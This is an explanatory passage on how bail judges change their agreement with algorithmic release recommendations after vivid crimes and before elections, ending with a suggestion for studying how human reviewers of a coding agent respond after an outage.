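The bail judges released fewer defendants after a shocking case, but probably not because they had learned from it. In these cases, a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while already on pretrial release. Over the judge's next four shifts, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points, mostly because the judge overrode more recommendations to release. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed, so the extra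 caution hadn't made the judges any better at picking out risky defendants.

The algorithm may have recommended detaining the defendant in the shocking case, so the case wasn't clear evidence that the algorithm had made an error. Usually a different judge had ordered the release. Angelova and colleagues think judges overreacted because the event was vivid, and they found the effect among the weaker judges but not the better ones. Fear of being the next judge in the news would produce much the same pattern, and the court's data can't rule out that explanation.

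Elections change how closely judges are scrutinized without changing the algorithm that advises them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), bail judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Scrutiny raised the judges' agreement with the algorithm but lowered agreement among the freelancers in Almog's experiment. Voters may punish a judge for a release that goes wrong, while Almog's workers feared looking unsure of themselves.

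It is doubtful whether the judges were relying on the algorithm more. A judge who wanted to look tough before an election would detain more high-risk defendants even without a score, and would appear to be following the recommendation. If judges also followed more of the recommendations to release, that would be better evidence of reliance. Almog also points out that public attention and judges' career incentives both rise before an election, so the study can't separate their effects.

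After a coding agent causes an outage, reviewers can learn about its errors, and managers can also start watching the reviewers more closely. To tell which of these affects how reviewers work, a company could check whether they now reject more of the faulty changes or just more changes overall, and whether they return to their old habits once managers stop reading the approval logs.
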